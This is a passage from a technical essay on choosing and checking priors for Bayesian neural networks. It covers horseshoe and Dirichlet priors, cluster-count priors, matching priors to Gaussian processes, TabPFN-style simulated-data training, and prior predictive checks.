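The shared scale τ also has a half-Cauchy prior. With noise of standard deviation 1, the prior shrinks an observation by the fraction κ = 1/(1 + τ²λ²). If τ = 1, κ is as likely to be near zero as near one and less likely to be in between, so a plot of its density looks like a horseshoe. If τ = 0.1, κ has an 81% chance of being above 0.9, which removes nearly all of the observation, and a 2% chance of being below 0.1.

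The 2% matters because a large observation is strong evidence that λ is large for that weight. With τ = 1, the horseshoe moves an observation of 10 to about 9.8, much like the Cauchy prior discussed earlier. Simpson traces this behaviour to the half-Cauchy prior on the scales. Its density is finite and above zero at zero, which gives the weight's density a sharp spike there, and its tail falls off as a power of the scale, which gives the weight's density a power-law tail.

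Much of the theory treats the shared scale τ as fixed or unimportant, which Simpson considers a mistake. At τ = 0.1 most weights are expected to be negligible, and at τ = 1 far fewer are. If every weight is needed, a horseshoe prior can do badly, as Coulson and Wells found with vectors that had no zero entries.

### Dirichlet scale mixture priors

Arnstad and colleagues point out that the horseshoe puts almost no limit on the size of a weight once it escapes shrinkage, and that extreme scales can make sampling slow or unstable. They limit each scale smoothly, so that the variance of a weight cannot exceed a value c², which is itself unknown.

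Their main proposal, the Dirichlet scale mixture prior, treats the weights into each hidden unit as a group with a shared budget of variance. For the weight from input k to unit j,

wⱼₖ | τ, λⱼ, ξⱼₖ ~ Gaussian(0, τ²λⱼ²ξⱼₖ)

Here τ is a scale for the whole layer, λⱼ is a scale for the unit, and the ξⱼₖ are the shares of the budget, which add up to one. The shares have a Dirichlet distribution with concentration α, a standard way to divide a whole into random parts. A small λⱼ shrinks all the weights into the unit, and a small share shrinks one of them.

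With ten inputs and α = 0.1, the budget is typically about as uneven as if two inputs split it equally. With α = 10, it is divided almost equally among all ten. As α grows further, the shares become equal and the prior reduces to a more familiar one, such as a horseshoe with one scale per unit. ARD gives an input the same scale for every hidden unit, but here each unit has its own shares, so an input can strongly affect one unit and have almost no effect on another.

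If the budget is fixed, a larger share for one weight leaves less for the rest. But the budget is uncertain, and a large λⱼ raises the variance of every weight in the group. Arnstad and colleagues show that the weights' variances are negatively correlated only if the budget varies little enough relative to its mean. With p inputs, the variance of the budget divided by the square of its mean must be below 1/(pα). Heavy-tailed priors on λⱼ tend to push this ratio above that limit, and the variances are then positively correlated.

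In experiments on simulated and real data, these priors produced sparse networks that in effect used only some of their inputs. The networks were robust to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the inputs slightly to cause errors. They also had substantially fewer effective parameters than networks with standard priors and were easier to prune. The priors' advantages were clearest for moderately small data sets with correlated inputs.

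Arnstad and colleagues claim only competitive predictive accuracy, so the main argument for these priors is that they produce smaller and more robust networks. The designer still has to make choices, including α, the typical size of τ, and the tail of the prior on λⱼ. It is unclear how heavy the tails should be, and Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should reinforce or counteract the heavy tails that ordinary training often produces.

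### How many clusters?

Clustering models raise the same problem in a form where the calculations are easier. A marketing analyst might sort consumers into types. Neal argues that there is no reason to think there are only five types, and that their number surely has no limit, although some may be rare. A model with five clusters rules out a sixth in advance, just as a network with three hidden units rules out most functions.

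Neal's solution is to let the number of clusters go to infinity. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each new data point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one. With concentration α, the probability that point i starts a new cluster is

α / (i − 1 + α)

The first point always starts a cluster. With α = 1, the second starts a new one with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. Any number of clusters up to the number of data points is possible, so the formula does not look restrictive.

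The expected number of clusters is the sum of these probabilities. For 1,000 points and α = 1, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. For a million points, it is still only about 14. The prior probability that 1,000 points form at least 100 clusters is about 10⁻⁹³.

The data would need to supply about 214 nats, or 0.21 per point, to overcome this. They may well do so if the clusters are far apart. If the clusters overlap, the model will probably merge many of them, and the analyst may report a small number of consumer types mostly because α was set to 1.

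The remedy is again to treat the scale as unknown, here by giving α its own prior, which Neal mentions. Suppose α could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The probability of at least 100 clusters then rises from 10⁻⁹³ to about 19%, because that many clusters is typical when α is above about 27. A handful of clusters also remains plausible, because α still has a one-third chance of being below 1.

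The prior on the concentration α needs an upper limit or a thin tail, for the same reason that the prior on the scale of a network's weights does. In Linero's example of a Dirichlet process without the mixture, a half-Cauchy prior on α meant that the data had no effect on the model's inferences. A mixture is less prone to this failure, because two points can share a cluster without being identical.

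## Can a prior be set on functions or data instead of weights?

A designer can use a Gaussian process to express how quickly a function should change, or how widely its values should range, and then search for a weight prior that produces similar functions. Alternatively, the designer can write a program that generates the kind of data sets they expect, and train a network to make predictions for them. Both methods define the prior in terms of things people can judge, but it can still leave out plausible functions.

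### Matching a network to a Gaussian process

A popular Gaussian process has mean zero and covariance

Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = α² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²)

The amplitude α is the standard deviation of the function's value at any one input. The length-scale ℓ, another name for the range, controls how quickly the function varies. Someone who expects a room's temperature to drift by a couple of degrees over several hours might choose α = 2 degrees and ℓ = 4 hours. The correlation is then 0.94 between readings an hour apart and 0.02 between readings eight hours apart. The formula also makes every curve extremely smooth, which the designer may not have intended.

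Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues describe how to find a matching weight prior in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*. The procedure repeats a short loop:

1. Choose a set of inputs, called measurement points. In the regression experiments there were 100, of which 70% came from the training data and the rest were spread at random over the input range.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the network's current prior, typically 128 of each, and compute their values at these points.
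3. Estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of functions.
4. Adjust the weight prior slightly to reduce the distance.

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of functions is the average distance between paired functions, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. At a single input, if the outputs of both sets are Gaussian with mean zero, it is 0.80 times the difference between their standard deviations. In the earlier example of a network with 10,000 hidden units, standard Gaussian output weights gave the output a standard deviation of 71. If the target standard deviation is 1, the distance is about 56. Scaling the weights by 1/√N reduces it to about 0.2.

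With many measurement points there is no such simple formula, so Tran and colleagues use an equivalent definition:

W = max over φ of { E[φ(f) under the Gaussian process] − E[φ(f) under the network prior] }

Here φ gives each function a score, and its slope may not exceed 1. A second neural network serves as φ and learns to give high scores to functions from the Gaussian process and low scores to functions from the network prior. It trains for 200 steps before each adjustment to the weight prior.

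In the simplest weight prior, each layer has one standard deviation for its weights and another for its offsets, so a three-layer network has only six numbers to adjust. A hierarchical version treats each layer's variance as unknown and adjusts the prior on that variance. A third version transforms Gaussian draws into a more flexible distribution, but it has so many settings that Tran and colleagues tried it only in small, fully connected networks.

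The designer still has to choose α and ℓ, or give them priors. In the regression experiments, the prior on the length-scale ℓ had a median of √(2D) for D input dimensions, and its middle 95% covered a factor of about 50. The procedure uses the training inputs but not the labels, so it does not count the data twice.

### How much the matching helped

Tran and colleagues tested their priors on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with three convolutional networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly:

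| Prior | LeNet5 | PreResNet20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.65 | 85.34 | 81.47 |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.15 | 86.86 | 83.34 |
| Fixed hierarchical | 75.22 | 87.26 | 86.03 |
| Matched hierarchical | 76.51 | 88.20 | 87.03 |
| Five ordinary networks, averaged | 71.13 | 87.77 | 81.96 |

Matching improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. On VGG16, however, leaving the scale of the weights open helped more than choosing it carefully. Switching from a fixed Gaussian prior to a fixed hierarchical one added 4.6 points without any matching.

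Another test used active learning, in which the model selects the examples it is least certain about to be labeled. After ten rounds on a protein data set, the typical error was 4.43 with the fixed Gaussian prior and 4.04 with the matched one, with standard errors below 0.02. On an energy-use data set, the matched prior did slightly worse, 0.46 against 0.44, a difference well within the noise.

When Tran and colleagues drew LeNet5 networks from the fixed Gaussian prior, each network put nearly all of a set of handwritten digits into a single class. That class differed between draws, so the average over many draws looked reasonable. But the prior gave very little probability to networks that divide the digits fairly evenly among ten classes, as any good classifier must. Draws from the matched priors spread their predictions much more evenly.

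A designer could also try many weight priors and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. For a network with one hidden layer and four scales, trying nine values for each scale means testing 6,561 combinations. This took more than a day on 512 processor cores, and the best settings were only marginally better than those from matching, which can run on a laptop.

### What other methods let the designer control

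Daniel Flam-Shepherd and colleagues had tried to match networks to Gaussian processes in 2017, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = E[−log p_GP(f)] + E[log p_net(f)]

Both averages are over functions drawn from the network prior. The second term is hard to estimate because the density p_net has no formula. Minimising the first term alone would lead the network prior to put all its probability on the most probable function under the Gaussian process, a flat line at zero. This would exclude nearly everything the designer wanted to allow. Flam-Shepherd and colleagues dealt with this by stopping early. When Tran and colleagues tested matching with this divergence, the match improved for the first few iterations and then got worse, even with a more sophisticated estimate of the second term.

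Other researchers build the desired behaviour into the network itself. In the Poisson process radial basis function networks that Beau Coker and colleagues proposed in 2020, each hidden unit is a bump centred on a random point. The density of the centres controls how quickly the function varies, and a separate setting controls its amplitude. A designer who expects the function to be rough in one region and smooth elsewhere can make the centres denser in the rough region. The covariance above cannot represent this, because it has the same length-scale everywhere.

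The ridgelet prior, which Takuo Matsubara and colleagues published in 2021, allows a wider choice of Gaussian processes. The designer chooses a covariance and calculates a suitable weight prior directly from it, without a search.

The activation function can prevent a good match however carefully the designer sets the weights. A tanh network with moderate weights cannot reproduce a process whose curves stay jagged at every scale. In 2025, Marcin Sendera, Amin Sorkhei and Tomasz Kuśmierczyk therefore published a method that adjusts the activation functions along with the weight prior. The method also lets the weight prior depend on the length-scale and other hyperparameters, so the designer can change these without repeating the whole search.

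Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, replace the Wasserstein distance with a cheaper one. In the version they use,

distance² = 2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖M₁ − M₂‖²

where μ₁ and μ₂ list the average values at the measurement points under the two priors, and M₁ and M₂ contain the average products of the values at each pair of points. This needs no second network, but it gives up control of the tails. Two priors with the same means and covariances have a distance of zero even if one has much heavier tails. The distance would therefore not register the heavy tails of narrow networks, which matter most to a designer worried about near-exclusion.

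Linhard and Filippone also let the search shrink some weights' prior standard deviations to zero. This would normally fix each of those weights at a single value, but Linhard and Filippone then train these weights by optimisation, as in a non-Bayesian network. On standard regression problems, their method performed about as well as a fully Bayesian network, with distributions on only about half of the weights.

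### Inputs that the match does not cover

None of the methods that compare functions at measurement points can guarantee a match elsewhere. Suppose every measurement point is a whole number. We could add 10 sin(πx) to every function drawn from the network without changing any of the compared values, since sin(πx) is zero at whole numbers. A prior with only a few adjustable scales is unlikely to produce a wave like this that the comparison misses, and choosing the measurement points at random makes that even less likely.

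The network prior is more likely to differ from the Gaussian process outside the range of the measurement points. Far enough from the origin, every tanh unit is close to −1 or +1 and the network's output becomes flat, while curves from the Gaussian process keep rising and falling. Even a perfect match between −10 and 10 would not prevent this. Sendera and colleagues address the problem with periodic activation functions, which give the prior the same statistical properties everywhere.

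Linhard and Filippone point out that the mix of training and random inputs determines where the matching constrains the prior. Random inputs help the model to be suitably uncertain away from the data, but they cover a high-dimensional space very sparsely. In the CIFAR10 experiments, all the measurement points were training images, so the matching did not directly constrain how the network treats other kinds of image.

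The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network with finitely many weights and an ordinary Gaussian process is infinite when they are compared over complete functions. Lee, Koo and Kim (2026) explain in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* that this is because each gives probability one to a set of functions that the other gives probability zero. They avoid the problem by penalising unlikely values at a finite set of points.

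Their network is a neural differential equation. It predicts how quickly a ship's position and speed are changing, and a program adds up these changes to give a path. The designer would prefer to put a prior on the path, but calculating the distribution over paths is intractable. Lee and colleagues therefore apply a Gaussian process prior to the rates of change, at typically 20 to 50 states that represent where ships tend to be. For each component j, they add a penalty of

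½ fⱼᵀ K⁻¹ fⱼ

where fⱼ lists the network's predicted rates at these states and K is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian process. The penalty is small when the rates vary smoothly from state to state.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is weaker than a prior on paths, since two sets of rates can both satisfy it but lead to different routes. If the rates differed by a constant 0.1 metres per second, the predicted positions would be 60 metres apart by the end of the ten-minute forecast. On a week of ship movements around New York and New Jersey, they report better accuracy and better-calibrated uncertainty than with a prior on the weights alone.

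### Is a Gaussian process worth copying?

Wilson and Izmailov object that copying a familiar Gaussian process may discard what makes neural networks useful. The covariance above, for example, lacks a convolutional network's tendency to treat a pattern similarly wherever it appears, because it measures only the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt a few pixels to the left changes many of its pixels, so a process with a short length-scale would treat the original and shifted photographs as almost unrelated. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, also complain that such priors reduce Bayesian deep learning to an approximation of Gaussian processes.

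The more closely a network's prior matches a Gaussian process, the stronger the case for using the Gaussian process directly. If two models have the same prior over functions and the same likelihood, Bayes' rule gives them the same posterior, so a perfectly matched network would make exactly the same predictions as the Gaussian process. With a few thousand observations, the Gaussian process would be simpler to use. With far more, the network might still need less computation, but that would be its only advantage.

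In practice the match is imperfect, which probably helps with image recognition. Adjusting one or two scales per layer cannot undo the convolutions, so the network still tends to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

The target Gaussian process in the CIFAR10 experiments may also have barely distinguished one photograph from another. Its length-scale had a median of 512. If the pixel values are standardised, two randomly chosen images are about 78 apart, so at that length-scale the process gives their outputs a correlation of about 0.98. Matching the network to this process may therefore have mainly set the overall size of the outputs. If so, the improvements in the table show the value of a sensible output scale and are little evidence that Gaussian processes describe photographs well.

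Tran and colleagues concede that their choice of target is "essentially heuristic" and that no theory shows it is better than the alternatives. Their procedure needs only samples from the target, so a designer who can simulate more realistic functions could use those instead.

### Writing the prior as a simulator

A designer who can simulate realistic data can avoid choosing a weight prior at all by training a prior-data fitted network, a method Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. The designer writes a program that draws a random mechanism and uses it to generate a data set. The labels of some rows are hidden, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the data set. This is repeated for millions of data sets, each generated by a new mechanism. The user then gives the trained network a real data set, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further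 training.

The network's predictions approach the Bayesian ones because of how training scores them. Let p(y | x, D) be the correct Bayesian prediction under the simulator and q(y | x, D) the network's prediction. The training loss is the average of −log q at the true label. For any given data set D and input x,

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[−log p(y | x, D)] + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest only when the network makes the Bayesian prediction.

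Suppose the simulator draws a coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses the coin eleven times, and hides the last toss. Among the simulated data sets that begin with ten heads, the eleventh toss is also heads 11/12 of the time. A network that minimises the loss therefore predicts heads with a probability of about 92%, which is what Bayes' rule gives. It never computes a posterior for the coin, and its weights are fixed after training.

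The simulator is the prior, so it can exclude hypotheses like any other prior. If it only drew coins with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, then even after a thousand heads in a row, the Bayesian prediction for the chance of heads on the next flip would be just under 0.6. The trained network might not even give that answer, because such a run has a probability of about 10⁻²²⁴ under this simulator and would never have appeared in training.

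### TabPFN

The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained on about 100 million simulated tables. For each table, the simulator randomly chooses general properties, such as the number of rows and columns, and then a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Random noise enters at the graph's starting points, and small neural networks, decision trees and rules for sorting values into categories transform it as it passes along the arrows. The simulator adds more noise at each step, picks some points as columns and another as the label, and may distort or delete some of the values.

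With a program that simulates datasets, a designer can encode knowledge that would be very hard to express as a distribution over weights. For example, real tables often have missing values, so the simulator includes them in its tables and the network learns to handle them. The designer also doesn't need to decide how complicated the mechanism is, because the simulator draws the size of the graph at random from a wide range. The trained network in effect averages over the possibilities, much as a hierarchical prior does.

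Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with established methods on 29 classification and 28 regression problems, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each problem so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. In classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method that combines many decision trees. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost to 0.822 and TabPFN to 0.952. The untuned TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to fit and predict. In regression, TabPFN's lead over CatBoost with default settings was smaller, 0.923 against 0.872. Hollmann and colleagues recommended other methods for larger data sets and for regression functions that are far from smooth.

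Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, has since expanded the network and the simulator. Its report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model that handles tables of up to a million rows and is still trained only on simulated data. In September 2026 its strongest version ranked first on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets. It won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional method, but only 57% with the best competing model of the same kind.

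The lead did not last long. In November, Neuralk-AI's model Seldon won more than half of its comparisons with the standard version of TabPFN-3.5 on each of three benchmarks, according to the company's report *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Seldon also learned only from simulated tables. It ranked fourth on TabArena.

These results are strong evidence that a simulator can be a useful prior for real data. They don't show how much of the progress came from better simulators, because the networks changed too. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of TabPFN.

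### Data that the simulator leaves out

Giving a structure a very small prior probability is more dangerous when a network learns from simulated data than when the posterior is computed exactly. Suppose one in a billion simulated data sets has a certain structure. Exact Bayesian inference could bring that structure to even odds after about 207 observations, if each added 0.1 nats of evidence for it. But if a network is trained on 100 million simulated data sets, there is only about a 10% chance that even one of them has the structure. The network may still predict well if the structure resembles a more common one, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

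TabPFN-2.5, an earlier version, handled slow waves well but had trouble with functions that oscillate rapidly. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that better sine functions in the simulator largely solved the problem. The same update filled other gaps in the simulator by adding tables with spatial patterns, tables with rows ordered in time, and tables in which the cases to be predicted differ systematically from the training cases.

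Neuralk-AI built artificial tests to look for such gaps in ten models, not including TabPFN. In one test, the label depends on whether the number of ones among eight yes-or-no columns is even, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each of the 256 possible combinations appears about six times in the training data, so taking the majority label for each would come close to the best possible accuracy of 95.4%. Seldon reached that figure, but five of the ten models scored between 51% and 63%, not much better than guessing. In another test, where the label depends on the sign of sin(50x), TabICLv2 scored 50%, compared with a best possible score of 94.5%.

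The data in the first test contained enough information, so the models must have failed because of what they had learned or because of their architectures. *Seldon TFM family* does not separate these two causes. The company also chose the tests itself, and its smaller model came first overall. Still, it is striking that a model can do well on ordinary tables and fail to learn a rule that a simple count would reveal.

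The designers of Seldon's simulator discard any simulated table whose columns cannot predict the label. This avoids wasting training time, but the prior then gives no probability to the columns being useless. A real table may be like this, and a model with this prior could report a weak pattern where there is none.

Real tables also differ from simulated ones in less artificial ways. A hospital may want predictions for its patients from a model trained only on other hospitals' data, or predictions for next year from last year's data. On a benchmark that includes such problems, *TabPFN-3.5* ranked first overall, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks did best on new groups, later time periods and very large tables. Table size may explain part of the gap on later periods, since many of the time-ordered tables were also large. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched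 the best conventional methods on both new groups and later periods.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that differences between simulated and real lending data can make predictions less accurate and their stated confidence less reliable. It concludes that only tests on real lending data can show whether the prior is suitable. The same surely applies in medicine, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that tabular foundation models have no general advantage over established methods.

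### Learning a prior from related data sets

A designer who already has data from similar problems can use them instead of writing a simulator. Hollmann and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training TabPFN further on a family of sine curves. This improved its predictions for a new sine curve, especially when the new curve was more like the ones in training.

Rochussen and Fortuin learn a prior over a network's weights from related data sets. They place a Gaussian prior on each hidden unit's incoming weights and learn its mean and covariance. The data sets share this prior, but each has its own posterior.

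Computing a separate posterior for every data set would normally be slow, so Rochussen and Fortuin train helper networks to speed this up. For each observation, a helper network outputs a target value for every unit in a layer, together with a noise level. Finding the layer's weights is then a linear regression, whose posterior has an exact formula. The method draws weights for the first layer from this posterior, uses them to compute the inputs to the second layer, and continues to the output. Training rewards both good predictions for points held out from each data set and a close approximation to the posterior.

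A prior learned from only a few data sets can be too narrow. Suppose a treatment had effects of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 in five hospitals. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.37. It gives an effect of 4 or more in a sixth hospital a probability of about 6 in a trillion, although five hospitals are far too few to justify such confidence.

Rochussen and Fortuin fix the prior on some of the weights and learn it for the rest. For example, the weights in the last layer can keep a standard Gaussian prior while the priors on the earlier layers are learned. Fixing the prior on more weights makes the overall prior broader, so it is less likely to exclude whatever the first few data sets did not contain, but also less well suited to the problem. Many related methods, known as neural processes, do not allow this choice, because the same parameters store the prior and make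 the predictions.

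## How can a prior be checked before it meets the data?

The simplest way to find out what a prior assumes is to draw samples from it and look at the results, which statisticians call a prior predictive check. The check needs no observations and no posterior, so it takes little compute even for a network whose posterior would take days to sample. It is good at exposing priors that favour absurd functions but much worse at exposing priors that leave out plausible ones, so designers need an extra test for such omissions.

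### The procedure

For a neural network, the check goes as follows:

1. Draw every hyperparameter and weight from the prior.
2. Compute the network's outputs at a set of inputs, and add noise if the aim is to simulate data.
3. Repeat this for perhaps 1,000 networks and plot some of the functions.
4. Summarise each function by quantities the designer understands, such as its range, its steepest slope, or the share of its predictions that are more than 99% certain.
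5. If the results look wrong, revise the prior and start again.

*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends first choosing a summary of the simulated data, then setting thresholds beyond which few simulated values should fall. The prior should make extreme values rare without making them impossible. Setting the thresholds in advance seems wise, because a researcher who is eager to move on can judge almost any set of curves reasonable.

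Some checks test whether simulations show the expected general pattern. In a model of predators and prey, *BayesFlow 2* (2026) plots simulated populations to confirm that they rise and fall in cycles. Other checks test whether a prior is too restrictive. *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) simulates 1,000 outbreaks and concludes that the priors let the model fit a wide variety of situations.

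The designer also has to choose the inputs. *PriorWeaver* (2025) presents a tool for analysts who have no data set yet. The analyst sketches a histogram for each input, and the tool draws 100 values from each to make 100 cases. It then predicts the outcomes with ten draws from the prior, and the analyst looks for implausible predictions, such as negative incomes. Because the tool draws each input independently, it may generate a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A strange prediction for such a case doesn't necessarily mean the prior is wrong.

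### Neal's separating lines

Neal's example of the separating line shows the whole process. His first prior drew each line's closest point to the origin uniformly from a disc of radius three, so few lines passed through the middle, as described earlier.

Neal explains the gap by imagining a nearly vertical line that moves from left to right. For the line to stay within five degrees of vertical, its closest point to the origin must remain inside a wedge that narrows to nothing at the origin. A point drawn uniformly rarely lands near the origin, so the distance r has density 2r/9 instead of the constant 1/3 he wanted. The probability that a line passed within 0.1 of the origin was therefore 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 30. After he made the distance uniform, a new plot looked right.

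He could see the gap because lines in a plane are easy to draw and he expected them to cover the plane evenly. With 100 inputs, the same mistake would not be visible.

### A classification problem with two opposite failures

Suppose that a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from 100 standardised inputs. The log-odds of a yes are β₁x₁ + … + β₁₀₀x₁₀₀, and each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. In a typical case the squared inputs add up to about 100, so the log-odds have a standard deviation of 10τ:

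| Standard deviation of each coefficient | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Predictions below 0.01 or above 0.99 | Predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 13% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1 | About 1 in 230,000 | 97% |

The first prior treats nearly every problem as easy, and the last nearly excludes a problem in which the inputs predict the outcome well.

*Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of check into an automatic test. The test divides the outcome scale into buckets of equal width and requires the prior to put a minimum share of its probability in each. This catches missing outcomes as well as excessive ones. With ten buckets and a minimum of 5%, the test would reject the first and last priors in the table and accept the middle one. Jarma and colleagues acknowledge that the test can wrongly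 pass a distribution that varies sharply within a bucket.

The middle prior has a more serious problem, which the test also misses because it pools predictions from many draws. Within a single draw the coefficients are fixed, so if the inputs are roughly independent, the log-odds vary from case to case with a standard deviation equal to the length of the coefficient vector. That length is 3, give or take 0.2, in almost every draw, so in nearly every simulated problem about one case in eight is predictable with more than 99% certainty. If half the cases in the real problem were that predictable, the length would have to be about 6.8. The probability of a length of at least 6.8 is about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷ under the middle prior and about 10⁻⁹⁰⁶ under the narrow prior. Even under the wide prior, the probability of a length of 6.8 or less is only about one in a million. The remedy is to learn τ from the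 data, as in a hierarchical prior.

The choice of summary can also hide the problem. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a similar check with 2, 4 or 15 binary inputs and standard Gaussian coefficients, summarising each of 1,000 simulated data sets by its share of yeses. The shares were spread out with two inputs but clustered near zero and one with 15. If the inputs were standardised, this summary would probably look harmless, because large positive log-odds in half the cases would balance large negative ones in the other half and keep the share near 50%.

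A designer can also choose a prior for the predictions and derive the prior for the parameters from it. *Logistic regression models* (2025) starts with a uniform prior on the predicted probability, which corresponds to log-odds with a standard deviation of about 1.8, and derives a prior for the coefficients. In simulations with one input and 15 observations, the derived prior gave about a tenth of the mean squared error of a vague Gaussian prior. The difference shrank as the sample size grew.

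### Air pollution denser than metal

Gabry and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, applied the check to a model of human exposure to air pollution. The model predicts the logarithm of the fine-particle concentration at ground monitors from the logarithm of a satellite estimate, and the relationship can vary between regions. They compared vague priors, which give the intercept and slope mean zero and variance 100, with tighter ones, which give both a variance of 1 and centre the slope on 1, and found that the vague priors produced impossible data.

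A simplified calculation, ignoring noise and regional differences, shows how unrealistic the vague priors are for a place where the satellite estimate is 20 micrograms per cubic metre. Under these priors, the logarithm of the concentration has a standard deviation of about 32. About 38% of predictions exceed 22,000 micrograms, far beyond the worst city smog, and about one in six implies air denser than osmium, the densest metal. Only 9% fall between 1 and 1,000 micrograms. The tighter priors put 72% in that range and still give about 1% to concentrations above 22,000, so they do not rule out extreme values.

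Gabry and colleagues also suggest looking through simulated data sets one at a time, like a flip book, which can reveal problems that an average doesn't show. For example, in Tran and colleagues' image classifiers, each draw from the fixed Gaussian prior put nearly all the digits in one class, even though the average looked reasonable.

Heavy-tailed priors on hyperparameters can produce absurd data. Gelman and colleagues point out that a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 gives a standard deviation above 50 about 1.2% of the time. With 100 such independent standard deviations, the chance that at least one exceeds 50 is about 70%. They suggest thinner tails for designers who are confident about their units, and warn against giving too many parameters heavy tails.

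### Exact results for deep networks

Simulation gives little information about the probability of rare events. If none of 1,000 draws has some property, its probability might be 0.1% or 10⁻²³. For some networks, the probability can be calculated from a formula instead. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact distribution of the output at a single input for networks with Gaussian weights and no offsets. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan obtained similar results at about the same time.

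Take a network with L layers of weights, m units in each hidden layer, and an input vector of length 1. If every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, the output has mean zero and variance

(m/2)^(L−1)

For 100 units and four layers of weights, the variance is 125,000 and the standard deviation about 354. To obtain a chosen output variance s² instead, the designer can leave the first layer's weights at variance 1 and give every weight in the later layers a variance of

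(2/m) × (s²)^(1/(L−1))

In the same network, an output standard deviation of 2 requires a standard deviation of about 0.18 for these later weights.

Matching the variance does not fix the tails. Noci and colleagues measure them by the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the output divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian, and for these networks it is

3 × ((m + 5)/m)^(L−1)

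With four layers of weights, the kurtosis of the output is about 3.5 at width 100 and 10 at width 10. With ten layers at width 10, it is about 115. The same analysis also gives the probability that the output is exactly zero because every unit in some layer has switched off. With ten layers of weights, this probability is about 25% at width 5, which few designers would expect, and negligible at width 100.

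Like the earlier result, these formulas cover one input at a time, so a designer still has to simulate to learn anything about the shapes of the functions.

### Software for the specification stage

Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, describes a package for clinical trials that helps to turn experts' estimates into a prior and to compare that prior with data before anyone fits a model. Suppose that the prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the data give an estimate y with standard error s. The comparison rests on

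z = (y − μ)/√(σ² + s²)

A value far from zero means the data would be surprising under the prior. In a made-up cancer trial, two experts' combined prior for the response rate had a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, and 18 of 40 patients (45%) responded. A result at least this far from the prior mean would occur about half the time under that prior. For a sceptical prior centred on 20%, the figure was about 2.6%, and the package reported a mild conflict.

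This comparison needs a summary of the observations, so it can be done before fitting the model but only after collecting the data. It also cannot detect a prior that is too vague. For example, raising σ to 100 would bring z close to zero, even though a response rate can't exceed 1. Simulating from the prior would reveal that mistake immediately. The package handles six standard distribution families and at most two outcomes at once, so it is little help with a network's weights. Other tools, such as priorsense, diagnose conflicts in models that are already fitted.

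### Functions that never appear

Absurd curves are easy to spot in a plot of prior draws, but missing ones are easy to overlook. In the network with one hidden unit, for example, if the output weight has a standard Gaussian prior, the largest rise or fall among 1,000 draws will be about 6.6. Every curve may look sensible, and the designer will notice that changes of 20 are missing only if they think to look for them. With a standard deviation of 4, about 12 of the 1,000 curves would change by 20 or more.

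It also helps to write down some plausible functions first, including awkward ones such as a sudden step or a rapid wave. The designer can then draw many functions from the prior and record how close the nearest one comes to each. Even a good prior will rarely produce a close copy of a detailed function, so it is better to compare several priors, or to look for broad features such as the size of the step.

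In a more demanding version, the designer simulates as much data from one of these functions as they expect to collect, then fits the model to the simulated data. If the model fails to recover the function, the prior may have nearly excluded it, although poor approximate inference could also be the cause. This check requires computing a posterior but uses no real data. Jarma and colleagues automate a related test, which simulates data from known parameter values and checks whether the posterior intervals contain those values.

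Rochussen and Fortuin trained neural network priors on sawtooth waves, step functions and synthetic heartbeat signals, and samples from the trained priors were almost indistinguishable by eye from the originals. So if an ordinary Gaussian prior never produces anything close to a sawtooth, the architecture may not be the cause.

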